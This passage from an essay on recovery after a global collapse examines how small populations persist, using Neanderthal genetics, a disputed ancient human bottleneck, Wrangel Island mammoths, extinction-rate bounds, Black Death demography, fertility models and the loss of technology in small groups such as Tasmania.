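Genetic studies cited by Vaesen and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the Neanderthal population was 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until about 38,000 years ago, shortly before Neanderthals died out. That span is about 13,500 human generations. If a population just met the standard of a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, and its risk of extinction stayed the same, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting that long.

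The Neanderthals' effective size was close to 3,700, the level below which Mawass and colleagues expect harmful mutations to outweigh helpful ones. Neanderthals may well have carried a heavy genetic burden. Harris and Nielsen, whom Vaesen and colleagues cite, estimate that Neanderthals' average fitness was at least 40 per cent lower than modern humans'. But a population can be less fit than another and still replace itself.

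Some Neanderthal groups were tiny. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains*, analysed the DNA of a male Neanderthal who lived about 110,000 years ago at Denisova Cave in Siberia. Because his parents were related, both copies were the same in about 24 per cent of his genome, compared with 1 to 6 per cent in early modern humans. Massilani and colleagues infer from the lengths of these identical stretches that he and two other Neanderthals from the region lived in populations of fewer than 50. One of the other two had lived at the same cave several thousand years earlier and was genetically very similar to him, so Neanderthals there may have lived in such small groups for millennia.

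Completely isolated groups of that size would have been in danger within a few centuries, so some movement between neighbours presumably kept them alive. The species outlasted many of its local populations, including this eastern one, which Neanderthals with western ancestry replaced between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago.

This division into local groups also makes the total population harder to estimate. Rogers (2024), in *Genetic Evidence for Geographic Structure within the Neanderthal Population*, notes that a standard method shows effective population size falling about fivefold in the 20,000 years before each fossil individual died. These individuals lived at very different times, so if the declines were real, the whole species would have had to crash repeatedly, shortly before each of them died. A simpler explanation is that an individual's recent ancestors mostly came from one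 small area and were related to each other, while more distant ancestors came from a wider region.

### A disputed bottleneck in our own ancestry

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, estimate that our ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. If so, the population stayed close to extinction for 117,000 years and then grew.

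No DNA survives from that time, so they inferred the population's size from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Their method, FitCoal, uses the site frequency spectrum, which is a count of how many genetic variants occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Population size affects these counts because two copies of a gene tend to have a more recent common ancestor in a small population. Of the pairs of gene copies with no common ancestor after the 117,000-year period, about 85 per cent would have one within it, by the earlier formula for the loss of variation, with an effective size of 1,280 and 24 years per generation. With an effective size ten times as large, only 17 per cent would. When these ancestors lived affects the balance between rare and common variants, and FitCoal searches for the population history that best reproduces the balance in living people.

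The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Early Ancestral Bottleneck Could've Spelled the End for Modern Humans* (2023) reports that our ancestors may have lost genetic diversity equal to about 66 per cent of today's level during the bottleneck. It suggests that cold, drought and the loss of prey caused the bottleneck, and that a milder climate and the control of fire helped the population grow afterwards.

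Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact* (Deng, Nielsen and Song, 2024) points out that Hu and colleagues detected it in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of today's African and non-African populations had not yet separated 900,000 years ago, so a real bottleneck should have left traces in the genomes of both.

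Deng and colleagues also constructed a population history with only a mild decline that would leave almost the same site frequency spectrum as the severe bottleneck. When they gave FitCoal this spectrum, it wrongly inferred a sharp bottleneck. Two other programs, Relate and MSMC2, recovered roughly the right history from simulated genomes. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, also found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

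In July 2026, members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct the milder history. When simulated data contained a severe bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) adds that FitCoal's predicted spectrum matched a benchmark of ten billion simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's was much less accurate. It also reports no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African populations, which would answer the first objection.

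The second objection is harder to answer this way, because Deng and colleagues argued that FitCoal finds a bottleneck when there is none, and success on data that contain one cannot rule that out. Mushi's errors would matter if they had distorted the spectrum that Deng and colleagues gave to FitCoal. The reply also cites a gap in the African fossil record, but *Did our ancestors nearly die out?* describes the human fossils and archaeological remains from this period as relatively sparse, so a gap is weak evidence of a population crash.

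Our ancestors may not have formed a single population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans* finds that the genomes of 26 present-day populations fit a model with two ancestral groups much better than a model with one. The two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 290,000 years ago, with one contributing 79 per cent of the ancestry of people today and the other 21 per cent. If a method assumes one freely mixing population, such a separation could appear in its results as a change in population size. For now, the 117,000-year bottleneck is too doubtful to be strong evidence that a tiny human population can last.

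### The mammoths of Wrangel Island

The woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, off the north coast of Siberia, are a firmer case because scientists have DNA from animals that lived at different times. Mammoths became isolated there about 10,000 years ago. Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues to why the species went extinct* reports that the island population began with at most eight animals, jumped to 200 or 300, and stayed at that level until it died out. Dehasque, Morales and colleagues (2024) studied 21 genomes in *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction* and found that the population remained stable for about 6,000 years after its quick recovery.

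Wrangel Island's woolly mammoths suffered lasting genetic damage when their population was founded. *Mitogenome evolution in the last surviving woolly mammoth population* reviews early studies which found that diversity dropped abruptly when the island became isolated, then held steady or rose slightly. The most harmful mutations became rarer over time, probably because animals that inherited two copies seldom had young. But inbreeding continued to reduce the mammoths' fitness, and *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* found more defects in an island animal than in one from the mainland, where the effective population size had once been about 13,000.

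*Functional Architecture of Deleterious Genetic Variants in the Genome of a Wrangel Island Mammoth* suggests that genetic defects may have contributed to the extinction of the island's mammoths. But Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* (2024) reports that about 300 breeding animals remained until a few generations before they died out. Something then destroyed the population very quickly, and nobody knows what. A slow mutational meltdown would have reduced their numbers earlier, but the defects may still have made the mammoths more vulnerable to a sudden threat, such as a new disease.

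### Why small populations can persist

| Population | Size | Duration | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* before farming | Varied, poorly known | About 200,000 to 300,000 years | Farming |
| Neanderthals | Effective size of 3,000 to 3,900 | About 360,000 years | Extinction |
| Proposed bottleneck in our ancestry | 1,280 breeding individuals | 117,000 years (disputed) | Population growth |
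| North-west African foragers | Unknown | At least 7,000 years | Migrants brought farming |
| Wrangel mammoths | About 300 breeding animals | About 6,000 years | Extinction |

These cases contradict the claim that a small population must quickly recover or die out. The claim is more plausible for a population far below its carrying capacity, which has room to grow but is vulnerable while it is small. The first eight mammoths on Wrangel Island were in this position, and their descendants soon filled the island. The population then stayed small because the island could feed only an estimated 150 to 800 mammoths. It was metastable, lasting for thousands of years and then disappearing within a few generations.

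*Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample Found in Ancient Wolf's Stomach* notes that while some species survive at low numbers for a long time, others decline rapidly.

### How well the comparison holds

Most of the sizes in the table are effective sizes, and the headcounts were probably larger (up to 70,000 for the Neanderthals). Long-run effective size also depends heavily on the smallest generations. A population with an effective size of 10,000 in nine generations out of ten and 500 in the tenth has a long-run effective size of about 3,450. The Neanderthals could therefore have been considerably more numerous for most of their history than they seem from their DNA.

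Failed groups are mostly missing from this record too, since a band of 300 people who died out after two centuries would probably have left no trace. The proposed bottleneck is even more affected by selection, because nobody would be here to study it if our ancestors had died out 900,000 years ago. The Neanderthals and the mammoths avoid that bias, but researchers would have found much less evidence of them if they had lasted only a few generations.

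The survivors of an industrial collapse would differ from ancient foragers too. Foragers grew up with the kind of local knowledge that the Franklin expedition lacked, and few people today have it. Some of their prey, including mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses, is now extinct. The lack of knowledge would matter most in the first years, since children born after the collapse would grow up learning whatever their parents had worked out. A damaged ecosystem could remain a problem for much longer.

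### How high could the natural extinction rate be?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the length of human history to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Like the earlier model with two exits, theirs assumes a constant rate, μ per year, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Humanity would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving for 200,000 years if μ were 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. They therefore consider a rate above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and a rate above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible.

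| Record of survival | Unlikely to be higher than | Almost certainly not higher than |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These rates are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. The last row also depends on treating the whole genus as one continuing population, but the genus included several species and survived as long as any one of them did. If a species lasted 500,000 years on average, one species would have a 1.8 per cent chance of lasting two million years, but the chance that at least one of five independent species would last that long is 8.8 per cent. The survival of the genus is therefore weaker evidence about the risk to one species.

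Survivor bias could distort this estimate, because only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can calculate its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this with four models. In the simplest, the ability to make scientific observations appears at random, with the same small chance each year. As that chance approaches zero, the likelihood of a 200,000-year record changes from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt), which raises the 1-in-87,000 limit only to about 1 in 50,000.

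The correction is small because a high extinction rate would also mean that any observers appeared early. Suppose that humans typically died out after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop. The few lineages that developed science before dying out would have done so after about 1,000 years on average, whereas ours took at least 200,000 years.

In two other models, the chance of developing science rises over time or science requires several steps in sequence. The bias remains limited in both unless early science is almost impossible. In the fourth model, science takes a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, so our survival so far would be no evidence about the risk.

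Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed delay is implausible because modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it became widespread elsewhere. But if farming had to wait for the mild climate after the last ice age, part of the delay may have been fixed, and the 200,000-year record would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Evidence from other species is less open to this bias. The median known lifespan of human-like species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction is constant, these lifespans correspond to extinction rates of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year. The highest rate cited for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per year, which is above the strictest limit for *Homo* but well below the limits from our species' history.

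Natural disasters that could threaten the species are also rare. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the volcanic outpourings linked to mass extinctions come once every 20 to 30 million. Smaller supereruptions may occur every 17,000 years, but they need not threaten the species. The largest eruption of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

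A stagnant world's chance of recovery depends heavily on which limit is used for the extinction rate. If the yearly chance of recovery is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the world recovers 99 per cent of the time with a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 870,000, 90 per cent with 1 in 87,000, and 58 per cent with 1 in 14,000. In a rough draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez uses the 1-in-870,000 figure to estimate a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery.

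The limits cover only natural dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they exclude leftover nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and human-made climate change. Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft suggested, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder.

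## Would the population grow back?

The population could grow well beyond the 8 million survivors, since farmers with ancient technology could feed about 200 million people. The calculations so far use an assumed growth rate of about 1 per cent a year until the population reaches that limit. Actual growth would depend mostly on how many children people had, and economists disagree about what determines that.

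### The Malthusian equilibrium

The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the best-known answer in 1798. If a plague kills many people but leaves the fields intact, the survivors have more land each, so they can abandon the poorest fields and harvest more per person. Better-fed parents have more children, and fewer of those children die, so the population grows. As it grows, each family has less land, and income falls until births only just replace deaths, a state called the Malthusian equilibrium.

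A small model shows how long this might take:

y = y₀ · √(K/N)

growth per year = 0.5% × log₂(y/y₀)

N is the number of people, K is the carrying capacity, y is income per person, and y₀ is the income at which births equal deaths. With half as many people, each person has twice as much land but cannot work it as thoroughly, so income rises by 41 per cent instead of doubling. The logarithm gives the number of doublings, so each doubling of income adds half a percentage point to yearly population growth.

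Suppose a plague halves a world of 200 million farmers.

| Years after the plague | Population | Income compared with before | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 41% higher | 0.25% |
| 100 | 123 million | 27% higher | 0.17% |
| 200 | 143 million | 18% higher | 0.12% |
| 400 | 170 million | 8% higher | 0.06% |
| 800 | 192 million | 2% higher | 0.01% |

The population returns slowly to its old ceiling because the extra income that drives growth shrinks as numbers rise. The 8 million survivors would start much further below the ceiling. In the model, their income is five times y₀ at first and their numbers grow by 1.2 per cent a year, reaching 100 million after about 430 years and 180 million after about 950. The fivefold income is unrealistic because no family could farm 25 times as much land by hand, so early growth might well be slower.

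Malthus thought that equilibrium income had to be bare subsistence. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use "Malthusian" more broadly, for any model in which natural resources limit the population. In such a model, if people want small families, the population could stop growing while they still live fairly well.

### The Black Death as a test

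Between 1347 and 1352 the Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europe's population. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, call it a comparatively "pure" demographic shock. It killed people but left land, livestock, buildings and tools untouched, so it is close to the event in the model.

England fits the model well. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) plots wages against population from 1250 onwards. Between 1300 and 1450, a period of repeated plagues, the population halved and real wages rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost the same as in 1300.

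The population recovered slowly, partly because the plague kept coming back. But Bouscasse and colleagues also find that population growth responded weakly to income, rising by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade when income doubled. The half a point a year in the model above is based on this range. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the population needed more than 100 years to make up half of a loss from plague. Two earlier studies that they cite put this half-life at 107 and 431 years.

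It is less certain that higher wages speed up population growth than the return to 1300 levels suggests. In the main estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues, a near-tripling of wages adds about 3 per cent to population growth per decade, but the 95 per cent interval runs from minus 6 to plus 12, which includes zero. If people worked fewer days a year after the plague, as some historians believe, the estimate rises to 9 per cent and the interval, from 5 to 14, excludes zero.

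Population loss did not always raise incomes elsewhere. In northern Italy, wages and income per person both rose over the 50 years after the plague, as Malthus would have predicted. In Spain, both fell steeply until the end of the century. One explanation, which Jedwab and colleagues report, is that Spain was a "frontier economy" with plenty of land and few workers even before the plague. More land per person therefore helped little, while the loss of farmhands seriously damaged agriculture.

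Deaths also disrupted trade and the division of labour. Jedwab and colleagues found that a region that lost 10 per cent of its people to the plague was, on average, 13 to 15 per cent smaller in 1400 than before the plague, so the loss had grown over the first half-century. *Pandemics and Cities* (2020), by the same three economists, found that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, though some never did. Winchester had 5,000 to 8,000 people before the plague and about 3,000 in 1377, and it stayed small. City figures overstate natural growth, however, because people moved in from the countryside.

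A global collapse would leave the whole world short of workers and damage trade far more than the plague did. The survivors' first decades might therefore look more like Spain's than Italy's, even if Malthusian effects dominated later.

### Three models of fertility

Fertility in modern countries has fallen since the industrial revolution even as people have grown much richer, and few people defend the Malthusian model as an account of the present. Alexandrie and Eden therefore compare it with two other models, asking what would happen to the population in the long run if many people died but the land, farms and factories survived.

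In the first alternative, social norms determine family size. Couples want two children, for example, because everybody around them has two, and they still want two even if wages change. If half of humanity dies, every later generation is half as large as it would otherwise have been, unless the norms change.

The second alternative is the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility. Parents in this model value their own consumption, the number of their children and how well those children will live. When workers become scarce, wages rise, and richer parents can afford more children. But each child also takes time (16 per cent of a parent's working time in Alexandrie and Eden's version), so if wages rise by half, so do the earnings a parent gives up for each child. Some parents will respond by working more and having fewer children.

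Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the disaster. With Alexandrie and Eden's standard values, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than about 13 per cent. A larger loss grows over time, and it grows most, relative to its initial size, when about 35 per cent of people die. Alexandrie and Eden warn readers to conclude only that a loss can grow this way, because both the model and its values are uncertain.

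These results matter for Parfit's view that losing the last 1 per cent of people would be far worse than losing the first 99 per cent. His view holds if the population returns to its old level. But if the population stays 99 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, a war that kills 99 per cent of people also removes 99 per cent of all future lives, and killing the survivors too would remove only 1 per cent more. Judged by the number of lives lost, losing the first 99 per cent would then be far worse.

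### When the disaster destroys capital too

Nuclear wars and asteroids destroy buildings and machines as well as people. Alexandrie and Eden consider a war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Suppose output is the square root of the product of workers and machines. A hundred workers with 100 machines produce 100 units, and 50 workers with 50 machines produce 50, so output per worker is one unit in both cases. Wages and wealth per person have not changed, so parents have no economic reason to change the size of their families. The population stays half as large as it would have been, both in the Barro-Becker model and under fixed norms.

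This result is more robust than the 13 per cent threshold because it doesn't depend on the exact values in the model, but it does depend on what else the disaster destroys. In a later summary, Alexandrie says that it holds in the Malthusian model only if natural resources shrink in the same proportion as people and capital. If a war killed half the world's people and destroyed half its factories but left most of its farmland, land per person would nearly double, and the population would again tend to grow back. Alexandrie and Eden avoid this problem in their main calculation by assuming that machines and buildings can substitute for natural resources in the long run. They also leave out any effect of population on technological progress, and they doubt that the Barro-Becker model would hold for ever.

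Technology determines how well machines can substitute for land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more land would have raised English output by about 5.4 per cent before the industrial revolution, but only by about 2.9 per cent in 1860, when coal and steam had replaced much of the wood and muscle power that land used to supply. Over the same period, the time needed to regain half of a population loss rose from more than 100 years to several hundred. Survivors who went back to farming by hand would depend on land again, so a permanent loss seems much less likely for them than for a damaged society that kept its industry.

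### Would small families outlast the collapse?

Norms about family size could still hold the population down for a while, even in a world of farmers. A woman who had planned to have one or two children would not want five just because civilization had collapsed. Norms were also slow to change in the other direction, since birth rates in developing countries often began to fall only many years after death rates had.

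Suppose a catastrophe leaves 1 billion people alive. If they rebuild quickly using books and surviving equipment, then schools, pensions and contraceptives return within a few generations and shorten any baby boom. The population might then level off far below 8 billion, even though technology had recovered.

If survivors rebuild slowly, the population might grow as it did in the Middle Ages, when the world's population rose by roughly 0.1 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 years to grow from 1 billion to 8 billion. If every woman instead had four children who grew up, the population would double each generation and reach 8 billion in three generations, or about 80 years.

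The medieval growth rate is probably too low an estimate for people with land to spare. In 1300 much of the good land in countries like England was already farmed, and plague later cut the population repeatedly. The islanders of Pitcairn and most of the surviving indigenous societies in Brazil grew by 3 to 4 per cent a year when they had room. Growth of even 1 per cent would turn 1 billion people into 8 billion in about 210 years. Ancient farming could not feed that many people, however, so beyond a few hundred million, technology would limit growth, rather than the number of births.

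### What 1.5 children per woman would do

Fertility norms could prevent regrowth, not just slow it. Where nearly all children survive, women need to have about 2.05 children on average to keep the population level. The figure is above 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born. Two thirds of humanity now live in countries below this level, according to Geruso and Spears (2023) in *With a Whimper*. In another essay, they put the average for the 115 richest countries at 1.5.

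Geruso and Spears project that, without any catastrophe, births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to fewer than 10 million a year by 2345 if the whole world settled at 1.5 children per woman after 2100. The last time so few people were born in a year was about 800 BCE.

They see no force that would push fertility back to two children per woman, because parents choose only the size of their own family. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950. It has not risen back above 2 in any of them. They also cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300.

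If a catastrophe left 1 billion people and they kept to 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be 1.5/2.05, or 73 per cent, as large as the last. After n generations the population would be

N = 1,000,000,000 × 0.73ⁿ

This population falls to about 5,000 after 39 generations, or 1,050 years. The table gives the same calculation for other fertility rates and lists places that had roughly those rates in 2023.

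| Children per woman | Where | Generations from 1 billion to 5,000 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 94 | 2,500 |
| 1.66 | United States | 58 | 1,560 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 39 | 1,050 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 23 | 610 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 17 | 460 |

These figures assume modern child survival. If one child in three died before growing up, 1.5 births would leave an average of only one surviving child per woman, and the population would fall to 5,000 in 460 years, as in the last row.

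If fertility stays this low, the population therefore never stabilises and slowly goes extinct. In the Malthusian model, a falling population brings higher incomes and more births. But at this constant fertility rate, the population shrinks by 27 per cent each generation whether it numbers 1 billion or 5,000, however much empty land there is. A population of 5,000 is also close to typical estimates of the minimum viable population.

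Geruso and Spears do not expect the arithmetic of decline to hold until only one couple is left. They worry more that a smaller humanity would be easier to wipe out. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people it threatens, and a larger population can raise the money more easily. If incomes are equal, a 0.1 per cent tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50 per cent tax on 10 million. The overview of their published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), leaves open whether the population would stabilise after a few centuries or continue to fall.

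### What could raise births again?

The 27 countries are weak evidence about a collapse because none of them lost its industry. Their fertility stayed low while their hospitals, schools and pharmacies were still open. A collapse would take away much of what people use to keep families small, and some of their reasons for wanting small families.

Contraceptives would soon run short, because pills and implants are made in factories and old stocks expire. This would raise births, though perhaps less than expected. Geruso and Spears note that fertility has been falling in France since the 1700s and in England and Wales since the 1800s, long before anyone sold a contraceptive pill. Couples determined to have few children can marry late, abstain or use withdrawal. These methods fail more often, but where small families were the norm, they would still hold births down long after the pills ran out.

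Children would also become useful again. In a rich country, parents support a child through many years of schooling and the child brings in nothing, but on a farm a ten-year-old can herd animals and weed, and grown children support their parents in old age. Without pensions, and with more children dying young, parents would have strong reasons to want several. This might reverse the fall in fertility, which economists commonly explain by children becoming less useful to their parents, but Geruso and Spears argue that no theory of the fall fits all the facts. For example, fertility in south India is below replacement even though only a minority of women there do paid work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that women's jobs keep families small.

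Preferences could also change for reasons unrelated to money. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf accuses Geruso and Spears of dismissing out of hand the possibility that later generations might want more children. Thirty-nine generations, about the time that separates us from the tenth century, is a long time for any custom to last. After a collapse, nobody beyond the first few generations would have known the world in which the custom arose.

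High-fertility groups might reverse the decline even if most people kept having few children. Suppose that 1 million of the 1 billion survivors belong to a religious community that doubles each generation, while everyone else averages 1.5 children per woman. The total falls to about 220 million after six generations. The community outnumbers everyone else by the seventh generation, and the total passes 1 billion again by the tenth, about 270 years after the collapse.

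That result requires the children to stay. If half of each generation leaves and adopts the habits of the majority, the community remains at 1 million. The rest of the population shrinks to about 3.7 million, at which point the people joining it each generation make up for its shortfall in births. The community grows only if the factor by which it would multiply each generation if everyone stayed, times the share of children who do stay, is greater than one. If 60 per cent stayed, it would grow by a fifth each generation and pass 1 billion after 38 generations.

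Geruso and Spears doubt that any group meets this condition for long. High fertility used to mean six children per woman and now often means 2.5, and studies find that the number of children people have is only weakly related to the number their parents had. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate that, where women average fewer than three children, differences between families raise overall fertility by about 4 per cent, which would lift 1.5 to 1.56. They also cite simulations by Warren in which a very fertile minority takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. By then, a majority of 1 billion averaging 1.5 children per woman would have shrunk to about 300,000.

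The survivors might not be a cross-section of humanity, however. A collapse of industry would harm subsistence farmers least and people who buy all their food most. Many of these farmers live in sub-Saharan Africa, the only major region where women still average more than two children. If most survivors were such people, the population would start out growing, without the collapse having to undo a norm of small families.

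## Would lost technology return, and how fast?

A world of farmers remains stagnant until it regains industry, however fast its population grows. But a larger population has a better chance of regaining industry, because it contains more people who might invent something and can keep skills that a small group might forget.

### How a small group can forget

Most apprentice boatbuilders build worse boats than their master. If all of them did, boats would get worse with every generation. The craft survives because an apprentice occasionally surpasses the master, and the next generation can learn from that apprentice.

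Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turns this idea into a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount a, and b measures how widely the results spread. The spread is lopsided, with a long tail of lucky successes, so the average learner falls short by a little less than a, namely a − 0.577b. In a group of N people whose skills vary in this way, the best person is on average b ln N better than the mean. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

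b ln N − (a − 0.577b)

The first term is the gain from copying the best person, and the second is the loss from copying imperfectly. They cancel out when the number of learners is

N* = exp(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 8, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the master, and the group needs about 1,700 learners (N*) to maintain its average skill. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.9b per generation. With 1,000, it falls by 0.5b per generation, and the group gradually loses the skill. N* is only about 230 for an easier skill with a/b = 6, and about 12,400 for a harder one with a/b = 10.

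Because of the logarithm, a much larger population can sustain only somewhat harder skills. Suppose a quarter of people learn any given craft, because children do not practise it and men and women divide the work. A band of 50 can then sustain skills with a/b up to about 3, a population of 4,000 up to about 7.5, and 8 million people in contact with each other up to about 15.

### Did this happen in Tasmania?

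Henrich built the model to explain the small toolkit of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had about 24 items in their toolkit. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears.

Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every 15 in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had also disappeared from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist suspects that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to copy.

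Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given skill, too few to sustain one with a/b = 8. The cold climate is a less likely explanation for Tasmania's loss of technology, because people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, seal nets, sewn clothing and good canoes. They also stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

People on other islands also lost useful skills. The people of the Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and had only flimsy bamboo rafts in the early twentieth century. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands lost their canoes too, but had begun to build them again by the mid-nineteenth century. The new ones were too crude for long voyages.

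Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. (Krist Vaesen also led the Neanderthal simulations.) They report that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made these easily by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make.

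Vaesen and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that the result depends on whom people copy. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or whatever most people do, population size has no link to skill. Henrich had shown that the threshold stays the same when learners sometimes copy a parent and otherwise copy the best person, so the model fails only where people hardly ever seek out the best. But they argue that studies of small societies suggest children learn mostly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied its best performers. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

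The wider evidence is mixed. Of eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues consider adequate tests, six found no effect of population size after accounting for other factors. The two exceptions covered societies that grew at least some of their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger ones had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. But larger societies also have more specialists, such as full-time smiths, who get more practice than a farmer who forges a blade once a year.

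*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* even found the opposite effect in an experiment with paper planes. The planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. Having more planes to study may have overloaded people's memories. The result shows that more teachers do not always help, though folding a paper plane is a poor test of crafts that take years to learn.

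Forgetting would therefore mainly threaten isolated bands. Rare skills would also be more vulnerable than common ones, because a rare skill may have only a few practitioners even in a population of millions. But the rarest skills are seldom the most useful. Rodriguez points out in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that survivors might forget how to perform brain surgery but would hardly forget that germs cause disease.

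### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer modelled the opposite process. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful ideas. Better techniques then feed more people, as in the Malthusian model. In symbols,

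growth rate of technology = g · N

growth rate of population = g · N/(1 − α)

where N is the number of people and g is the inventiveness of each. The share of output that depends on land is 1 − α. If it is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the population that the land can support by about 3 per cent.

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population, so it rises as population grows. That matches most of history. World population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. Growth reached 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, then slowed as richer parents had fewer children.

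Kremer also compared regions that lost contact with each other when the ice melted about 12,000 years ago.

| Region | Land area (million square km) | People per square km in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Less than 0.01 | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If size made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 120. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. But five regions is a small sample, and the larger ones also had more wild species to domesticate, so their larger populations may not fully explain the pattern.

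In two of the long population records that Kremer analysed, annual population growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If that relationship held, a world of 200 million farmers would take about 800 years to reach 1 billion, roughly the population when industry began to spread, whereas the real increase took about 1,200 years. A world of 5 million foragers would take 40,000 years to reach 1 billion, but the real increase took less than 10,000, so the relationship is a poor guide to the distant past.

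### A trap for small populations

A small population could become trapped if it loses technology as well as inventing it. Kremer notes that if such losses are possible, his model has several steady states and some paths that lead to extinction. He thinks this matters for places like Flinders Island but hardly for the world as a whole.

To see how a trap might work, let K be the number of people that existing techniques can support, and suppose that the population has grown to that level. People forget techniques at a constant rate d and invent new ones at a rate proportional to their number:

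growth rate of K = cK − d

Let c be half a percentage point per billion people, as above, and let d be 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent a century. The two rates are equal when K is 20 million. Suppose also that K cannot fall below 5 million, because the simplest foraging skills need few learners.

| People supported at the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 200 million | K reaches 1 billion after about 850 years |
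| 30 million | K reaches 1 billion after about 10,800 years |
| 10 million | K falls to 5 million after about 11,000 years and stays there |

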